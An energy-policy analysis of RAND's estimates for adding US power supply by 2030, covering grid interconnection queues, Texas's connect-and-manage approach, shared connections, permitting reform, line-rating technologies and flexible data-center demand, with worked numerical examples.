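Reforms to grid connections account for 65 to 130 GW of RAND's estimate, more than any other group of reforms. A new US power plant now typically opens about five years after its developer applies to connect it. Grid operators' studies take up much of that time, but the plant can take nearly three more years to open after the studies end.

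### One project's path through the queue

Suppose a developer wants to connect a 200 MW solar farm in a region that follows current federal rules. To apply, the developer must control 90 percent of the site and pay a deposit. The grid operator then groups the project with other requests in a "cluster" that engineers study together. Grid operators used to study requests one by one, in the order they arrived.

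The engineers work out which grid upgrades the whole cluster needs and divide the cost among the projects responsible. The average connection cost between 2019 and 2023 was $81 per kilowatt, according to ACORE's *Interconnection Barriers Continue and Fundamental Reforms are Needed* (2026), a brief from a renewable energy trade group. At that price, the solar farm would pay $16 million. The median was $375 per kilowatt in the 2024 cluster of SPP, the grid operator on the Great Plains. At that price, the farm would pay $75 million, nearly a quarter of what it costs to build.

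Developers can't learn what connecting will cost them without joining the queue, so some apply partly to find out and leave if the cost is too high. Suppose the solar farm and two other projects share a $90 million upgrade equally, and one of them leaves. The engineers then have to run the study again to find out whether the grid still needs the upgrade. If it does, the remaining two owe $45 million each instead of $30 million. If it doesn't, they owe nothing for it. The new result may lead another project to leave.

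PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) gives results for one cluster. Of the 306 projects that entered the first phase of study, 216 reached the second and 130 the third. The main studies in the three phases took 120, 183 and 152 days on average, about 15 months in all.

A developer who accepts the final cost signs an interconnection agreement and can start building. The median time from agreement to operation was 35 months for plants that opened in 2024, up from 19 months in 2015, according to *Queued Up* (2025) by Rand, Manderlink and colleagues. (Joseph Rand works at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, not at RAND.) Building a solar or wind farm usually takes less than a year, so most of the 35 months goes to waiting for permits, power buyers, equipment or new lines.

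A signed connection agreement also doesn't guarantee that a plant will be built. By the end of 2024, developers had withdrawn 43 percent of the capacity with agreements signed from 2000 to 2021, and only 42 percent was operating.

Projects that already have connection agreements matter far more for 2030 than new applications. A developer who applies in 2027 and takes the typical five years will open its plant in 2032. The American Public Power Association reports that 536 GW in the queue had a draft or signed agreement at the end of 2025. If 42 percent of that opened, it would add about 225 GW of nameplate capacity, about 50 percent more than the 151 GW that RAND seems to expect from new grid plants. But some of those plants would open after 2030, and some of the draft agreements will never be signed.

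### Waiting times and completion rates

Plants that opened in 2025 had a median wait of 5.1 years from connection request to operation, up from 3.2 years for those that opened in 2015. Of the capacity that entered the queue from 2000 to 2020, 13 percent was operating by the end of 2025. The table uses Berkeley Lab's data, which ACORE reports for every type of plant except gas. The gas completion rate comes from the previous edition of the lab's data.

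| Type | Capacity completed | Years of request | Median wait, plants opened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 17% | 2000–2019 | 3.4 years |
| Wind | 16% | 2000–2020 | 7.1 years |
| Solar | 11% | 2000–2020 | 5.9 years |
| Solar with batteries | 9% | 2000–2020 | 7.1 years |
| Batteries alone | 7% | 2000–2020 | 3.6 years |

The battery rate is misleadingly low because 30 percent of the battery capacity requested from 2000 to 2019 was still in the queue at the end of 2024, compared with 2 percent of the gas capacity. The battery rate will probably rise, while the gas rate is nearly final. A higher battery rate would matter for RAND's estimate because batteries count for much more than solar or wind when demand peaks.

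By the end of 2024, developers in Texas had completed 22 percent of the capacity requested there from 2000 to 2019, the highest rate of any region. The rate was 18 percent in New England, 14 percent in PJM, 9 percent in California, the Southeast and the rest of the West, and 8 percent in New York. For MISO and SPP, Rand and colleagues' totals for all years imply rates of about 14 and 12 percent, counting only capacity that had either opened or been withdrawn.

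Waits also differ by region. The median for plants that opened from 2018 to 2023 was 48 months in Texas, 56 in SPP, 61 in New York and 80 in California, according to Gorman, Kemp and colleagues (2024), in *Grid connection barriers to renewable energy deployment in the United States*.

### Why Texas is faster, and what it costs generators

In most regions, engineers check whether the grid could carry a new plant's full output under severe strain. If it couldn't, the developer pays for upgrades. ERCOT, the main Texas grid operator, uses a lighter study that doesn't focus on overloaded lines. Under this approach, called "connect and manage", ERCOT connects the plant and later orders plants to cut their output when lines are full.

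Since 2010, projects in ERCOT, the Texas grid operator's territory, have taken about 23 months on average to get from connection request to connection agreement, compared with about 35 months elsewhere. In April 2026 ERCOT had 453 GW of active requests and no study backlog, as Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues report in *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* (2026). Texas added about 43 GW of generation from 2020 to 2024, while PJM, a grid twice as big, added 18 GW, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Grid Connection and Congestion Management*. Connection rules can't explain the whole difference, since Texas also has plenty of sun, wind and open land.

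Generators give up revenue to connect faster. Suppose the 200 MW solar farm could produce 438,000 megawatt-hours a year and sell them at $30 each, earning about $13 million. If it has to discard 10 percent of its output because the lines are full, it loses $1.3 million. Congestion also tends to lower the price that plants behind the full line receive. A $5 drop on the remaining output costs another $2 million, so the farm loses about $3.3 million a year in total.

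That is still cheaper than a $75 million upgrade, which would cost $6 million a year in interest alone at 8 percent. But the developer knows the cost of an upgrade before building, whereas congestion can get worse afterwards. If three more solar farms connect to the same line, the first farm's losses may double or triple, and its owner can do little about it.

Texas customers also pay some of the cost of connecting new plants. Until January 2026, they ultimately paid for all the connection equipment. ERCOT then began charging developers for anything above a standard allowance. The allowance is $20 million for connections above 138 kilovolts, so most developers should notice little difference.

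Some of the capacity that connect and manage adds also isn't dependable, because a plant can't help meet peak demand if its transmission line is already full at that time. This is one reason Texas planners give additional solar in some congested areas almost no credit as dependable capacity.

Other regions already have something like the Texas approach on paper. Since 2003, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission outside most of Texas, has required them to offer an "energy-only" connection. A plant with this connection can use the grid when there is room but usually can't earn payments for being available at peak demand. RAND's September 2025 commentary lists energy-only connections among the ways to shorten the queue.

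Norris, Patino-Echeverri and colleagues compared the two services in *Is Energy-Only Interconnection Working?*, using more than 36,000 connection requests and 4,500 cost studies. They found that the energy-only service has so far been neither faster nor cheaper once a project triggers any upgrade. It used to save money because 80 percent of energy-only projects needed no upgrades, but that share has fallen to 10 percent as the grid has filled up. The researchers blame the way operators conduct the studies, because operators still look for upgrades that a plant willing to cut its output wouldn't need.

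A Senate bill, the Grid Connection and Congestion Management Act, would require grid operators to propose a connection service like Texas's within 180 days of enactment. Even if Congress passed the bill in early 2027, few plants using the new service would open before 2030.

### Sharing and reusing connections

RAND's quickest remedies avoid the main queue by using connections that already exist. Under surplus interconnection, a new plant shares an existing plant's connection and output limit. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Surplus Interconnection Service* gives the example of a 100 MW oil plant that runs only a few hundred hours a year, so its connection is idle more than 90 percent of the time. In the example, a developer adds a 25 MW battery that can run for four hours. Connecting that battery separately in New England would typically cost $2.5 million to more than $15 million.

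The oil plant and the battery share a 100 MW connection. On an ordinary evening, the plant is off and the battery supplies 25 MW. On the hottest evening of the year, the plant may already be using all 100 MW, so the battery can't add anything.

The battery still helps if the oil plant breaks down. Suppose the oil plant works 80 percent of the time when the grid needs it, and otherwise fails completely. Alone, it supplies 80 MW on average in those hours. With a battery that is always charged, the average is

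0.8 × 100 MW + 0.2 × 25 MW = 85 MW.

The 25 MW battery therefore adds only 5 MW of dependable capacity. With its own connection and an accreditation factor of 60 percent, it would add 15 MW. It could add the same amount at a solar farm, whose connection is unused after sunset. The gain RAND estimates depends heavily on where developers put the batteries. Rarely used gas and oil plants are poor sites for adding capacity at the peak, even though their connections are idle most of the year.

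The physical potential is much larger than RAND's range. GridLab (2025) cites University of California, Berkeley, research that found room for more than 850 GW of new generation at existing plants. Much of that would be solar and wind, which help less when demand peaks. Utility Dive reports that the Berkeley researchers also found that adding about 23 GW of six-hour batteries at renewable sites would make room for another 53 GW of solar and wind on the same connections, because the batteries can store output that would otherwise exceed the connection limit.

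Actual use is far lower, and Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) calls the approach underused. Grid operators' rules are one reason. MISO presumes that sharing a connection does no harm if the combined output stays within the limit, and developers there have begun to use the option. Developers have also begun to use it in SPP, which has a similar rule. California and New England restrict who can use surplus connections, and New York doesn't offer them. PJM has removed some of its restrictions, but few developers have used the new rules so far.

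Generator replacement lets a new plant take over the connection of one that is closing. The grid operator checks whether the new plant would strain the grid more than the old one did. If not, the developer skips the main queue. MISO, SPP and PJM allow this. Campbell and colleagues recommend that the other grid operators, including ERCOT, consider it. RAND wants regulators to standardize the rules.

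When an old plant closes, a new one can take over its grid connection and offset the loss of dependable capacity. A solar farm that replaces a coal plant this way makes up for only a small part of that loss, but a battery of the same size makes up for much more.

Developers also need to know where there is spare connection capacity. Plant owners have little reason to advertise capacity that a competitor could use, so RAND recommends making this information public. Virginia's Facilitating Access to Surplus Transmission Act goes further, requiring utilities to list sites with unused connection capacity and hold competitive tenders to fill them with solar and storage, according to RENEW Wisconsin's *Why surplus interconnection could be one of Wisconsin's most practical clean energy tools*. In MISO, by contrast, developers may share connections, but no regional rule requires utilities to look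 for opportunities to share them.

### Would faster studies or higher fees help more?

RAND also proposes speeding up studies by using temporary staff, outsourcing work and limiting how many projects enter the queue. The best evidence on what this could achieve comes from *An Empirical Analysis of the Interconnection Queue* (Johnston, Liu and Yang, 2026), which uses 7,492 hand-collected engineering studies covering 4,174 requests to connect to PJM's grid from 2008 to 2020.

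Under the process PJM used then, a project usually needed three studies. The last was officially supposed to take six months, but the median wait was 15 months, and one project in ten waited 36 months or more. A 10 percent increase in the number of projects with higher priority reduced a project's chance of receiving its last study in a given quarter by 12.7 percent on average.

High costs also led projects to withdraw. Projects with a cost above $100 per kilowatt in the second study were 17 percentage points more likely to withdraw before the third. But withdrawals did not systematically raise or lower costs for projects that had been sharing an upgrade, so projects harm each other mainly by causing delays.

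Johnston and colleagues then modeled each developer's choice between staying and leaving. A developer weighs the cost of waiting against what the project might earn, without knowing when the next study will arrive or how high the connection cost will be. Suppose a project is worth $20 million before connection costs, and the next study is equally likely to set those costs at $5 million or $35 million. The developer would finish the project at the low cost, earning $15 million, and leave at the high one. On average, staying is worth $7.5 million, minus the cost of waiting. If waiting costs $2 million a year, the developer should stay for a study that will take one year but leave if it will take four, even though the project might have been profitable.

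In the full model, many developers make this choice at once, and their decisions change the length of the queue for everyone else. When PJM delivers studies 50 percent faster, developers complete about 30 percent more capacity, or 18.4 GW, from the projects that entered the queue from 2012 to 2020, and the average wait falls by 20 percent. About a fifth of the extra capacity comes from developers changing their plans because they expect a faster queue.

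Entry fees help much less. The model includes three versions of a $20,000-per-megawatt fee, or $4 million for a 200 MW project.

| Fee design | Change in completed capacity |
|---|---|
| Never refunded | −0.3% |
| Refunded if the project finishes | +0.5% |
| All fees paid out to projects that finish | +3.2% |

The fees mostly deter weak projects, which cause little congestion because they would have left early anyway. The projects that hold up others are the more valuable ones, which stay longer and are more likely to finish. Most of the gain in the last two versions comes from payments to finished projects, not from a shorter queue.

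These results come from PJM's old process and could differ under cluster studies. Faster studies also can't shorten the wait for transformers or permits. But if a 30 percent gain applied to the 151 GW that RAND seems to expect nationally, it would eventually add about 45 GW of nameplate capacity.

RAND's brief gives only one range for all its connection reforms combined, so any split between them is a rough estimate. If that range is also nameplate capacity, sharing and replacing connections would have to supply about another 20 GW to reach the low end and another 85 GW, about a tenth of the 850 GW potential, to reach the high end. They would have to supply more than this by 2030, because most projects that benefit from faster studies starting in 2027 would open after that.

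### What federal reforms have achieved

In July 2023 FERC issued Order 2023, which requires grid operators to study projects in clusters and developers to pay higher deposits, prove they control their land, and pay penalties if they withdraw late. Operators previously had only to make "reasonable efforts" to finish studies on time, but now face deadlines and fines. They must also publish maps of available grid capacity. Results from the PJM model suggest that the faster studies will help more than the higher deposits and penalties.

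The US interconnection queue fell from nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023 to 2,061 GW two years later. California's fell by half, from 363 GW in 2023 to 182 GW in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). A shorter queue is easier to study, but it doesn't always lead to more supply. California's biggest drop was in batteries, from 146 GW to 43 GW.

Capacity with a draft or signed connection agreement also rose, from 408 GW at the end of 2024 to 536 GW a year later. S&P Global's *Five Key Takeaways from the 2026 US Interconnection Queues Analysis* (2026) finds that the share of projects with approved agreements has risen to over 22 percent, and credits the order. But Texas, where the order doesn't apply, also signed agreements for a record amount of capacity in 2025, so the order can't be the only cause.

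Campbell and colleagues found no strong evidence by June 2026 that connections had become faster. An improvement by then would have been surprising, because plants that opened in 2025 had typically applied around 2020. The real test of the new process is beginning now. In April 2026, PJM received 220 GW of applications for its first regular cluster under that process. MISO has announced more delays to its 2021, 2022 and 2023 clusters.

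SPP will plan new lines in advance and charge developers a set price per megawatt to use them, so developers will know most of their cost before applying. The fees in the PJM model, by contrast, bought only a place in the queue. FERC approved SPP's plan in March 2026, but developers may stay away if SPP sets the price too high.

### Fast tracks and the objection to them

Gas and other thermal plants dominate the reliability fast tracks in PJM, MISO and SPP.

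| Program | Projects selected or under study | Share from gas or other thermal plants | Known withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, 2025 | 11.8 GW initially | 70% gas | almost 4 GW |
| MISO | about 32 GW | 70% gas | another 8 GW |
| SPP | 13 GW | 72% thermal | not reported |

A fast track can shorten a project's wait for a study, but it can't add capacity to a full power line. Ten of the 51 projects selected for PJM's earlier fast track dropped out, mainly because of connection costs, which were about $90 million or more for nine of them and as high as $1.3 billion. In June 2026 FERC approved another PJM fast track, for up to ten large projects that can open within three years.

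Clean energy groups object that these programs favor gas plants and utilities' own projects, and let those projects take spare grid capacity ahead of developers who have waited for years. The trade association Advanced Energy United (2026) says the programs "have primarily benefitted costly thermal-generation projects". ACORE adds that solar, wind and batteries take less than two years to build, while gas plants take four or more.

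The groups have a commercial interest. Their objection is stronger for batteries than for solar and wind, which supply little power at peak demand. RAND includes batteries among the dependable projects it would connect first, and batteries can start operating sooner than gas plants. Storage makes up only 5 percent of SPP's program, plus any in the 14 percent that combines technologies. If the aim is dependable capacity by 2030, the programs should probably include more storage.

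### Rules for connecting data centers

Federal rules for connecting large loads such as data centers are still unsettled. In June 2026 FERC issued "show cause" orders, which require companies to justify their current rules or change them. In July ACORE called the orders helpful but said they don't do enough to plan for loads, power plants and transmission lines together.

Some grid operators have moved ahead with their own rules. SPP has created procedures for large loads with power plants on site or nearby, and a conditional form of connection. MISO has proposed a quick agreement for plants that serve a customer at the same connection point and send no power to the grid. Such a plant could get its agreement in months because it needs little study. The plant would help the data center open sooner, but other customers could not use its power.

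Rules that speed up the connection of data centers could also slow the connection of power plants. In Texas, requests to connect either one need the same engineers and grid models, and Campbell and colleagues warn that the surge in data center requests may make power plants wait longer.

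## How do permits and transmission lines limit new power?

A developer with a signed connection agreement still needs permits from local, state and sometimes federal agencies before building, and the finished plant needs a power line with enough spare capacity to carry its output. RAND estimates that faster permitting could add 16 to 54 GW by 2030, and that getting more out of existing lines could add 0 to 7 GW or slightly more.

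### Who has to approve a project

A gas plant on private land usually needs a county zoning permit, an air permit from a state agency and, in many states, a certificate from a siting board. It may not need separate federal approval. A solar farm on federal land in Nevada avoids most county zoning, but it needs a right-of-way from the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages much of the federal land in the West. Requesting one triggers several other federal reviews.

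| Approval | Who decides | When a project needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning or land-use permit | County or city | Most plants on private land |
| Siting certificate | State board or utility commission | Large plants in many states, most long lines |
| Air permit | Usually a state agency, under federal law | Plants that burn fuel |
| Right-of-way or lease | BLM or another federal land agency | Use of federal land |
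| Wetlands permit | Army Corps of Engineers | Filling wetlands or streams |
| Water quality certification | State | Federally permitted projects that discharge into water |
| Endangered species consultation | Federal wildlife agencies | Federal decisions that may affect protected species |
| Historic preservation review | The deciding federal agency, with state and tribal officials | Federal decisions that may affect historic places |

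The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they decide on it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Grid Policy for the AI Demand Surge* (2026) explains that the law applies to any project with a "federal nexus", such as one that needs a federal permit or federal land. Agencies exempt minor actions, write a short assessment for many others, and must prepare a full environmental impact statement for the largest projects. A study cited by Daily Legal News (2025) found that environmental reviews often total nearly 600 pages and take nearly five years.

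Projects on private land can also be subject to federal review. The research firm Wood Mackenzie lists wetlands, protected habitat, tribal land and transmission connections among the features that put solar, wind and storage projects at risk.

Long transmission lines are the hardest to permit because a developer needs approval from every state on the route and often from several federal agencies, as well as land rights from hundreds of owners. Permits for a new line take six and a half years on average, according to a trade group's figure cited in Berlin and Willey's *Expanding transmission infrastructure to achieve low-cost, reliable, and abundant energy* (2026). The paper also cites a Department of Energy study of more than 30 lines that found an average of around ten years. SunZia, a line that carries New Mexico wind power west, spent nearly two decades in permitting and lawsuits.

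### How RAND's remedies would work

RAND recommends that the government plan energy sites on federal land, review many projects together and coordinate its agencies better. With coordination, the wildlife, wetlands and land agencies can study a project at the same time instead of one after another. Planning lets the government steer developers to land with few conflicts before they spend money on a site.

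A single review that covers the projects in a whole area is called a programmatic review. For example, developers might propose ten solar farms with batteries in one valley. If the local federal office needs three years for each review and can handle two at a time, it approves the last pair after 15 years. If it first spends two years reviewing the whole valley, each project may then need only six months. Still handling two at a time, the office would approve all ten within four and a half years of starting.

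Much of that gain comes after 2030. If the office starts in January 2027 and each solar farm takes a year to build, two farms can open by the end of 2030 under separate reviews. Under the programmatic review, four can open by then, and the other six open in 2031 or 2032. An agency that has already finished a programmatic review can help far more by 2030 than one that is starting now.

RAND's brief gives a single range, 16 to 54 GW, for all the permitting reforms combined. If those figures are nameplate capacity, they equal 11 to 36 percent of the 151 GW that RAND seems to expect from new grid plants. The low end looks achievable, but the high end would require federal agencies to be holding up more than a third as much capacity as developers will finish without the reforms. Most plants are on private land, so reaching the high end would probably take many new projects on federal land.

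### What Washington changed in 2025 and 2026

At first, federal policy eased some limits on power supply and tightened others. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to speed up its use of the emergency authority that has since kept old plants open. Another order that month told energy agencies to put expiry dates in their regulations, according to the clean energy trade group BCSE. But in July 2025 the Interior Department added layers of review for solar and wind projects, and the administration halted some wind projects that already had all their permits.

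BLM also repealed a rule on conserving public land. The rule had allowed mitigation leases, which let developers make up for environmental damage by restoring public land elsewhere. The Clean Air Task Force (2026), an environmental group, argues that the repeal removed an option that sped up permits, particularly for geothermal plants. The government also lost 20 to 30 percent of the staff in some permitting roles in 2025 and 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need a U.S. Permitting Corps*. New deadlines are harder to meet with fewer people, and an agency that rushes a review may lose in court and have to redo it.

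The largest change came on December 3, 2026, when Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. It sets new deadlines for federal decisions on projects, as Patel reports in *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump* (2026). It also shortens the deadline for suing over an energy project from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). Lenders often hesitate to finance a project that a court could still stop, so the shorter deadline could let construction start sooner even where nobody sues.

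*How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), the Institute for Progress' analysis of the bill as the senators released it, describes changes to the reviews for wetlands, historic places and endangered species. States could take over some of the endangered species work. The bill also limited agencies' power to obstruct projects for political reasons, which addresses a complaint from wind and solar developers.

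The law strengthens FERC's power to approve transmission lines that states have not approved. A developer can go to FERC if a state has not approved or denied a line after a year, as St. John explains in *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (2026). Congress gave FERC a version of this power in 2005, but court decisions made it nearly useless.

The law also addresses who pays for transmission lines. A line from Kansas to Illinois, for example, crosses Missouri, and Missouri's regulators have little reason to approve it if their customers pay a share and get little of the power. Representative Josh Harder of California, who supports the bill, calls the cost-sharing rules "by far probably the most important part" in an interview with DiGangi for *BAAJA gives federal regulators 'bigger hammer' to break transmission blocks* (2026).

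States and counties still control most other approvals. A county can refuse to rezone farmland for a solar farm, and a state board can reject a gas plant. RAND's estimate leaves out most of these barriers.

Clean energy trade groups backed the permitting law, but the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club, which usually agree with them, opposed it, arguing that it weakens environmental laws and will help fossil fuels. The administration claims that the law will unlock $1.5 trillion in energy investment. Where that money goes is likely to be disputed, because one of the Democratic sponsors wanted more renewable projects and Trump has not been keen on them, Portuondo reports in *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (2026). The law's effect on dependable capacity in 2030 depends most on whether agencies treat batteries as favorably as gas.

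### Is environmental review the main cause of delay?

The Environmental Law Institute's *An "Abundance" of Questions* argues that focusing on NEPA distracts from more specific obstacles. Grid upgrades depend on federal agencies, regional grid operators and state utility commissions, and shortening environmental reviews doesn't get them to agree on a plan or on who pays for it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) similarly notes that much of Congress's interest in transmission permitting concerns issues other than permits.

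According to the Niskanen Center's *Evidence-based recommendations for overcoming barriers to federal transmission permitting*, only 3.5 percent of transmission projects in the 2010s went through the most rigorous federal review, but they made up 26 percent of the miles of new line. On average, they were almost ten times as long as the other projects. Federal review is rare for ordinary grid upgrades but common for the long lines that connect regions.

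Supporters of reform reply that counting the reviews understates the harm they do. Impact statements now routinely run to thousands of pages, and competitors and local groups sue to delay projects that would help the environment overall, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's *9 Ideas for Permitting Reform* (2025). The threat of a lawsuit also encourages agencies to write longer reviews. Developers may avoid routes that need a review, and Niskanen's count can't include lines that were never proposed.

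Both sides have a point, but the evidence for 2030 favors the skeptics. Federal review delays long transmission lines the most, and few of those could open by 2030 even if they got their permits now.

### Why new lines will come too late

A developer can build a data center in 18 to 24 months, while a new transmission line often takes seven to twelve years, the Foundation for American Innovation estimates. At that pace, a line proposed in 2027 would open between 2034 and 2039.

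The new federal authority does little to change this. A developer who applies to a state in early 2027 can't go to FERC until early 2028. If FERC then took one year to decide and construction took two, the line would open in 2031. The law also gives FERC many other new duties, and its main question is which to do first, according to *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?* (McCarthy, 2026).

Construction of high-voltage transmission lines has also slowed. Berlin and Willey report that the US built an average of 1,700 miles of new line a year from 2010 to 2014, 925 miles a year from 2015 to 2019, and only 350 miles a year from 2020 to 2023. According to the consultancy Brattle (2026), studies generally find that the country will need to double or triple its transmission capacity within a few decades.

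Replacing the wires on existing towers is quicker than building a new line because the owner already has the land, and modern cables can carry much more current. A University of California, Berkeley, and GridLab study found that doing this widely could quadruple how fast the grid adds transmission capacity by 2035. The new law exempts such projects from NEPA review. Rewiring could help some regions before 2030, but crews usually have to take a line out of service to do it, which is hardest to arrange for the busiest lines.

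### How existing lines can carry more

RAND's brief concentrates on three grid-enhancing technologies, which let operators carry more power on the lines they have.

Dynamic line rating adjusts the limit on how much current a line may carry as the weather changes. Current heats a wire, and a hot wire stretches and sags toward the ground. Utilities have traditionally set one limit for a whole season, assuming hot air and little wind. Sensors on or near the line can measure the actual conditions. PJM says these include weather stations, cameras and devices that detect the wire's tension or vibration.

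In a simplified model that ignores the sun, a wire sheds heat in proportion to the difference between its temperature and the air's, and the heat from the current rises with the square of the current. The limit therefore rises with the square root of the cooling:

new limit = old limit × √(new cooling ÷ old cooling).

A line might have a fixed limit of 1,000 MW, based on 40°C air and a wire that must stay below 100°C. On a 10°C day, the difference between the air temperature and the wire's maximum rises from 60 to 90 degrees, so the limit rises to 1,000 × √(90 ÷ 60), or about 1,225 MW. If a stronger wind increases the cooling by another 40 percent, the limit reaches about 1,450 MW.

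| Conditions | Air temperature | Line limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed for the fixed limit | 40°C | 1,000 MW |
| Cool day, same light wind | 10°C | about 1,225 MW |
| Cool day, stronger wind | 10°C | about 1,450 MW |
| Heat wave, same light wind | 45°C | about 960 MW |

The limit in the second row is an ambient-adjusted rating, which the operator can set with only a temperature forecast. The limit in the third row is a dynamic rating, which also requires wind data. The last row shows that an accurate limit can be lower than the fixed one, which improves safety but reduces the power the line may carry.

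Power flow control makes fuller use of parallel lines. Electricity divides among them according to their impedance (roughly, their resistance to the flow), so operators can't simply send it down the emptier one. Suppose two lines can each carry 1,000 MW, and the first has half the impedance of the second. The first takes two thirds of the flow, so it reaches its limit when the total is 1,500 MW and the second is carrying only 500 MW. A device that raises the first line's impedance to match the second's lets the pair carry 2,000 MW. Real gains are smaller because operators have to leave room in case a line fails.

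Topology optimization needs no new hardware on the lines. Software searches for switches that operators could open or close to route power around a full line. But a change that relieves one line may overload another. Planners therefore have to study this tool and power flow control with models of the whole network, as GridLab (2026) told Indiana officials, instead of just entering a higher limit for one line.

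### What US deployments have achieved

Dynamic ratings typically raise a line's average limit by 10 to 30 percent. PPL Electric Utilities, in Pennsylvania, began using them in PJM's market in 2022 and credits them with cutting congestion costs by tens of millions of dollars a year. Congestion costs arise when a full line forces the grid operator to run a more expensive plant. Weather, fuel prices and outages on other lines also affect these costs, so the ratings may not have caused the whole reduction.

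Many other US projects are still tests. The utility Exelon has put dynamic ratings on two Maryland lines to test one supplier's system before using it more widely, according to the AMP and WATT Coalitions' *Advanced Transmission Technologies*. WATT is a trade group whose members include companies that sell these tools. The coalitions point to Indiana's Twin Branch–Meridian line, which was one of the most congested in PJM in 2025. A few such lines account for much of the potential benefit, and a utility can equip them without changing the rest of its network.

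### Why RAND expects at most a few gigawatts

Advocates predict far larger benefits from the three tools than RAND does. The think tank R Street describes expected savings of billions of dollars a year, with upfront costs recovered within months. RMI estimated in 2024 that the tools could let 6.6 GW of new plants connect in five PJM states, almost as much as RAND's 7 GW for the whole country.

Much of the difference arises because RMI counts nameplate capacity, while RAND counts dependable capacity. RMI's 6.6 GW is from plants that are mostly solar, wind and storage. RAND's figures imply an average accreditation factor of 51 percent, which would reduce the 6.6 GW to about 3.4 GW of dependable capacity. Some of that gain may also belong in RAND's separate estimate for grid connections, since RAND says these tools can speed up connections.

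Dollar savings don't show how much dependable capacity a line gains either. Suppose plants that can supply 1,300 MW sit behind the line in the example. On a cool, windy day, the dynamic rating lets the line carry all 1,300 MW instead of 1,000 MW, which saves customers money. On the hottest afternoon of the year, when the region's demand peaks, the line can carry only 960 MW. The sensors might therefore recover their cost within months without adding any dependable capacity.

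In a region where demand peaks on cold mornings, the same sensors could add 225 MW or more during those peaks. RAND's upper figure of "7+" GW may be too low if winter peaks become the main danger and planners trust the sensors enough to rely on them. RAND's lower figure of zero is also realistic, because utilities may not install them.

### Why utilities have little reason to use them

Regulators let a utility earn a return on the money it invests. If the allowed return is 10 percent, a $50 million line rebuild earns the utility about $5 million in the first year, while $1 million of sensors earns $100,000. If the sensors solve the problem, the utility loses the chance to rebuild the line. The savings go to customers, who ultimately paid $20.8 billion in congestion costs in 2022.

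The incentive problem has been known since at least 2019, when a filing by the WATT Coalition quoted the US Department of Energy linking slow US adoption of dynamic ratings to regulations and incentives. The coalition asked FERC for a "modest, targeted incentive". One possible design lets the utility keep part of the savings. If the sensors save customers $10 million a year and the utility keeps 10 percent, it earns $1 million, ten times its normal return on the sensors. It would have to keep half the savings to match the $5 million from the rebuild.

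Utilities also have better reasons for caution, since they are responsible if a line overheats and their control rooms need new software and training. RAND lists limited data and operator capability as barriers alongside weak incentives, so paying utilities more wouldn't solve the problem on its own.

### Where FERC's rules stand

FERC's Order 881, published as *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022), already requires utilities to adjust their line limits for air temperature, which is simpler than dynamic rating. It also requires grid operators to be able to accept dynamic ratings. The deadline was July 2025, but grid operators asked for more time.

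Two other orders require only that planners consider the newer tools, so a utility can comply by studying a tool and rejecting it. Order 2023, the 2023 rule on connection studies, covers power flow control and advanced cables but leaves dynamic ratings and topology optimization optional. Order 1920, a 2024 rule on long-term planning, also covers dynamic ratings and line switching, according to Utility Dive.

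In June 2024, FERC went further with *Implementation of Dynamic Line Ratings* (2024), an advance notice that precedes a formal proposal. It raised the possibility of requiring line ratings to reflect sun and wind, with the wind requirement aimed at heavily congested lines. In July 2026, the commission was considering incentives instead, according to its chairman in Howland's *FERC eyes 'grid-enhancing technology' incentives* (2026).

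The new permitting law may require utilities to use advanced transmission technologies, but possibly not until after 2030. The version that senators released in September required FERC to write a rule mandating these technologies, according to *The bipartisan permitting bill gets transmission right* (Lala, 2026). FERC's Order 881 gave the industry about three and a half years to comply. If FERC finishes the new rule at the end of 2027 and allows as much time, utilities won't have to comply until mid-2031. Any gain by 2030 would then depend on utilities adopting the technologies before they have to.

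## Can backup generators and flexible data centers make room on the grid?

Utilities size the grid for its busiest hours, so it has room for more customers during the rest of the year. A data center that draws less power at peak times can connect without an equal amount of new capacity. RAND estimates that reforms to use this room could add 11 to 106 GW by 2030, the widest range of its four clusters.

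The invented region has 100 GW of dependable supply and a peak demand of 95 GW. Suppose demand exceeds 90 GW in only 40 hours a year before data centers that draw another 10 GW connect.

| Hours a year | Other customers' demand | Room left | Cut by data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 GW | 5 GW | 5 GW |
| 10 | 93 GW | 7 GW | 3 GW |
| 25 | 91 GW | 9 GW | 1 GW |
| 8,720 | 90 GW or less | 10 GW or more | none |

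These cuts in grid power, called curtailment, total 80 gigawatt-hours, about 0.1 percent of what the data centers would otherwise use in a year. Without them, the region would need another 5 GW of power plants that would run for at most 40 hours a year. The computers can keep running during a cut if the data centers make up the difference with generators or batteries.

RAND's 82 GW estimate leaves out backup generators and flexible demand because it assumes the grid must always meet data centers' full demand. After reserves, that capacity would support only about 70 GW of data centers. If each data center could cut its draw from the grid by a quarter at peak demand, the same capacity would support about 93 GW.

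### What RAND proposes

Data centers often keep backup generators in case the grid fails. RAND says existing rules and market incentives limit how much these generators can help during grid emergencies. It recommends changing the rules on backup generation, supporting cleaner alternatives to diesel, and redesigning tariffs, which set a utility's prices and terms for each type of customer. New tariffs could encourage data centers to switch to power plants on or next to their sites during emergencies. RAND also recommends demand response, in which customers agree to use less grid power when supply is short, usually in exchange for payment.

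Gas generators pollute less than diesel ones but usually need a pipeline, and batteries emit nothing on site but often run out after about four hours. An on-site plant that already runs all day can't free up more grid power in an emergency, because its output already reduces what the data center draws from the grid.

The range of 11 to 106 GW is wide largely because no one knows how many data centers would take part, or how much each would cut. If data centers making up 40 percent of the 118 GW that BloombergNEF expects in 2030 switched their whole load to backup generators, they would free up about 47 GW. If they only slowed their computing enough to cut their power use by a quarter, they would free up about 12 GW, close to RAND's low estimate.

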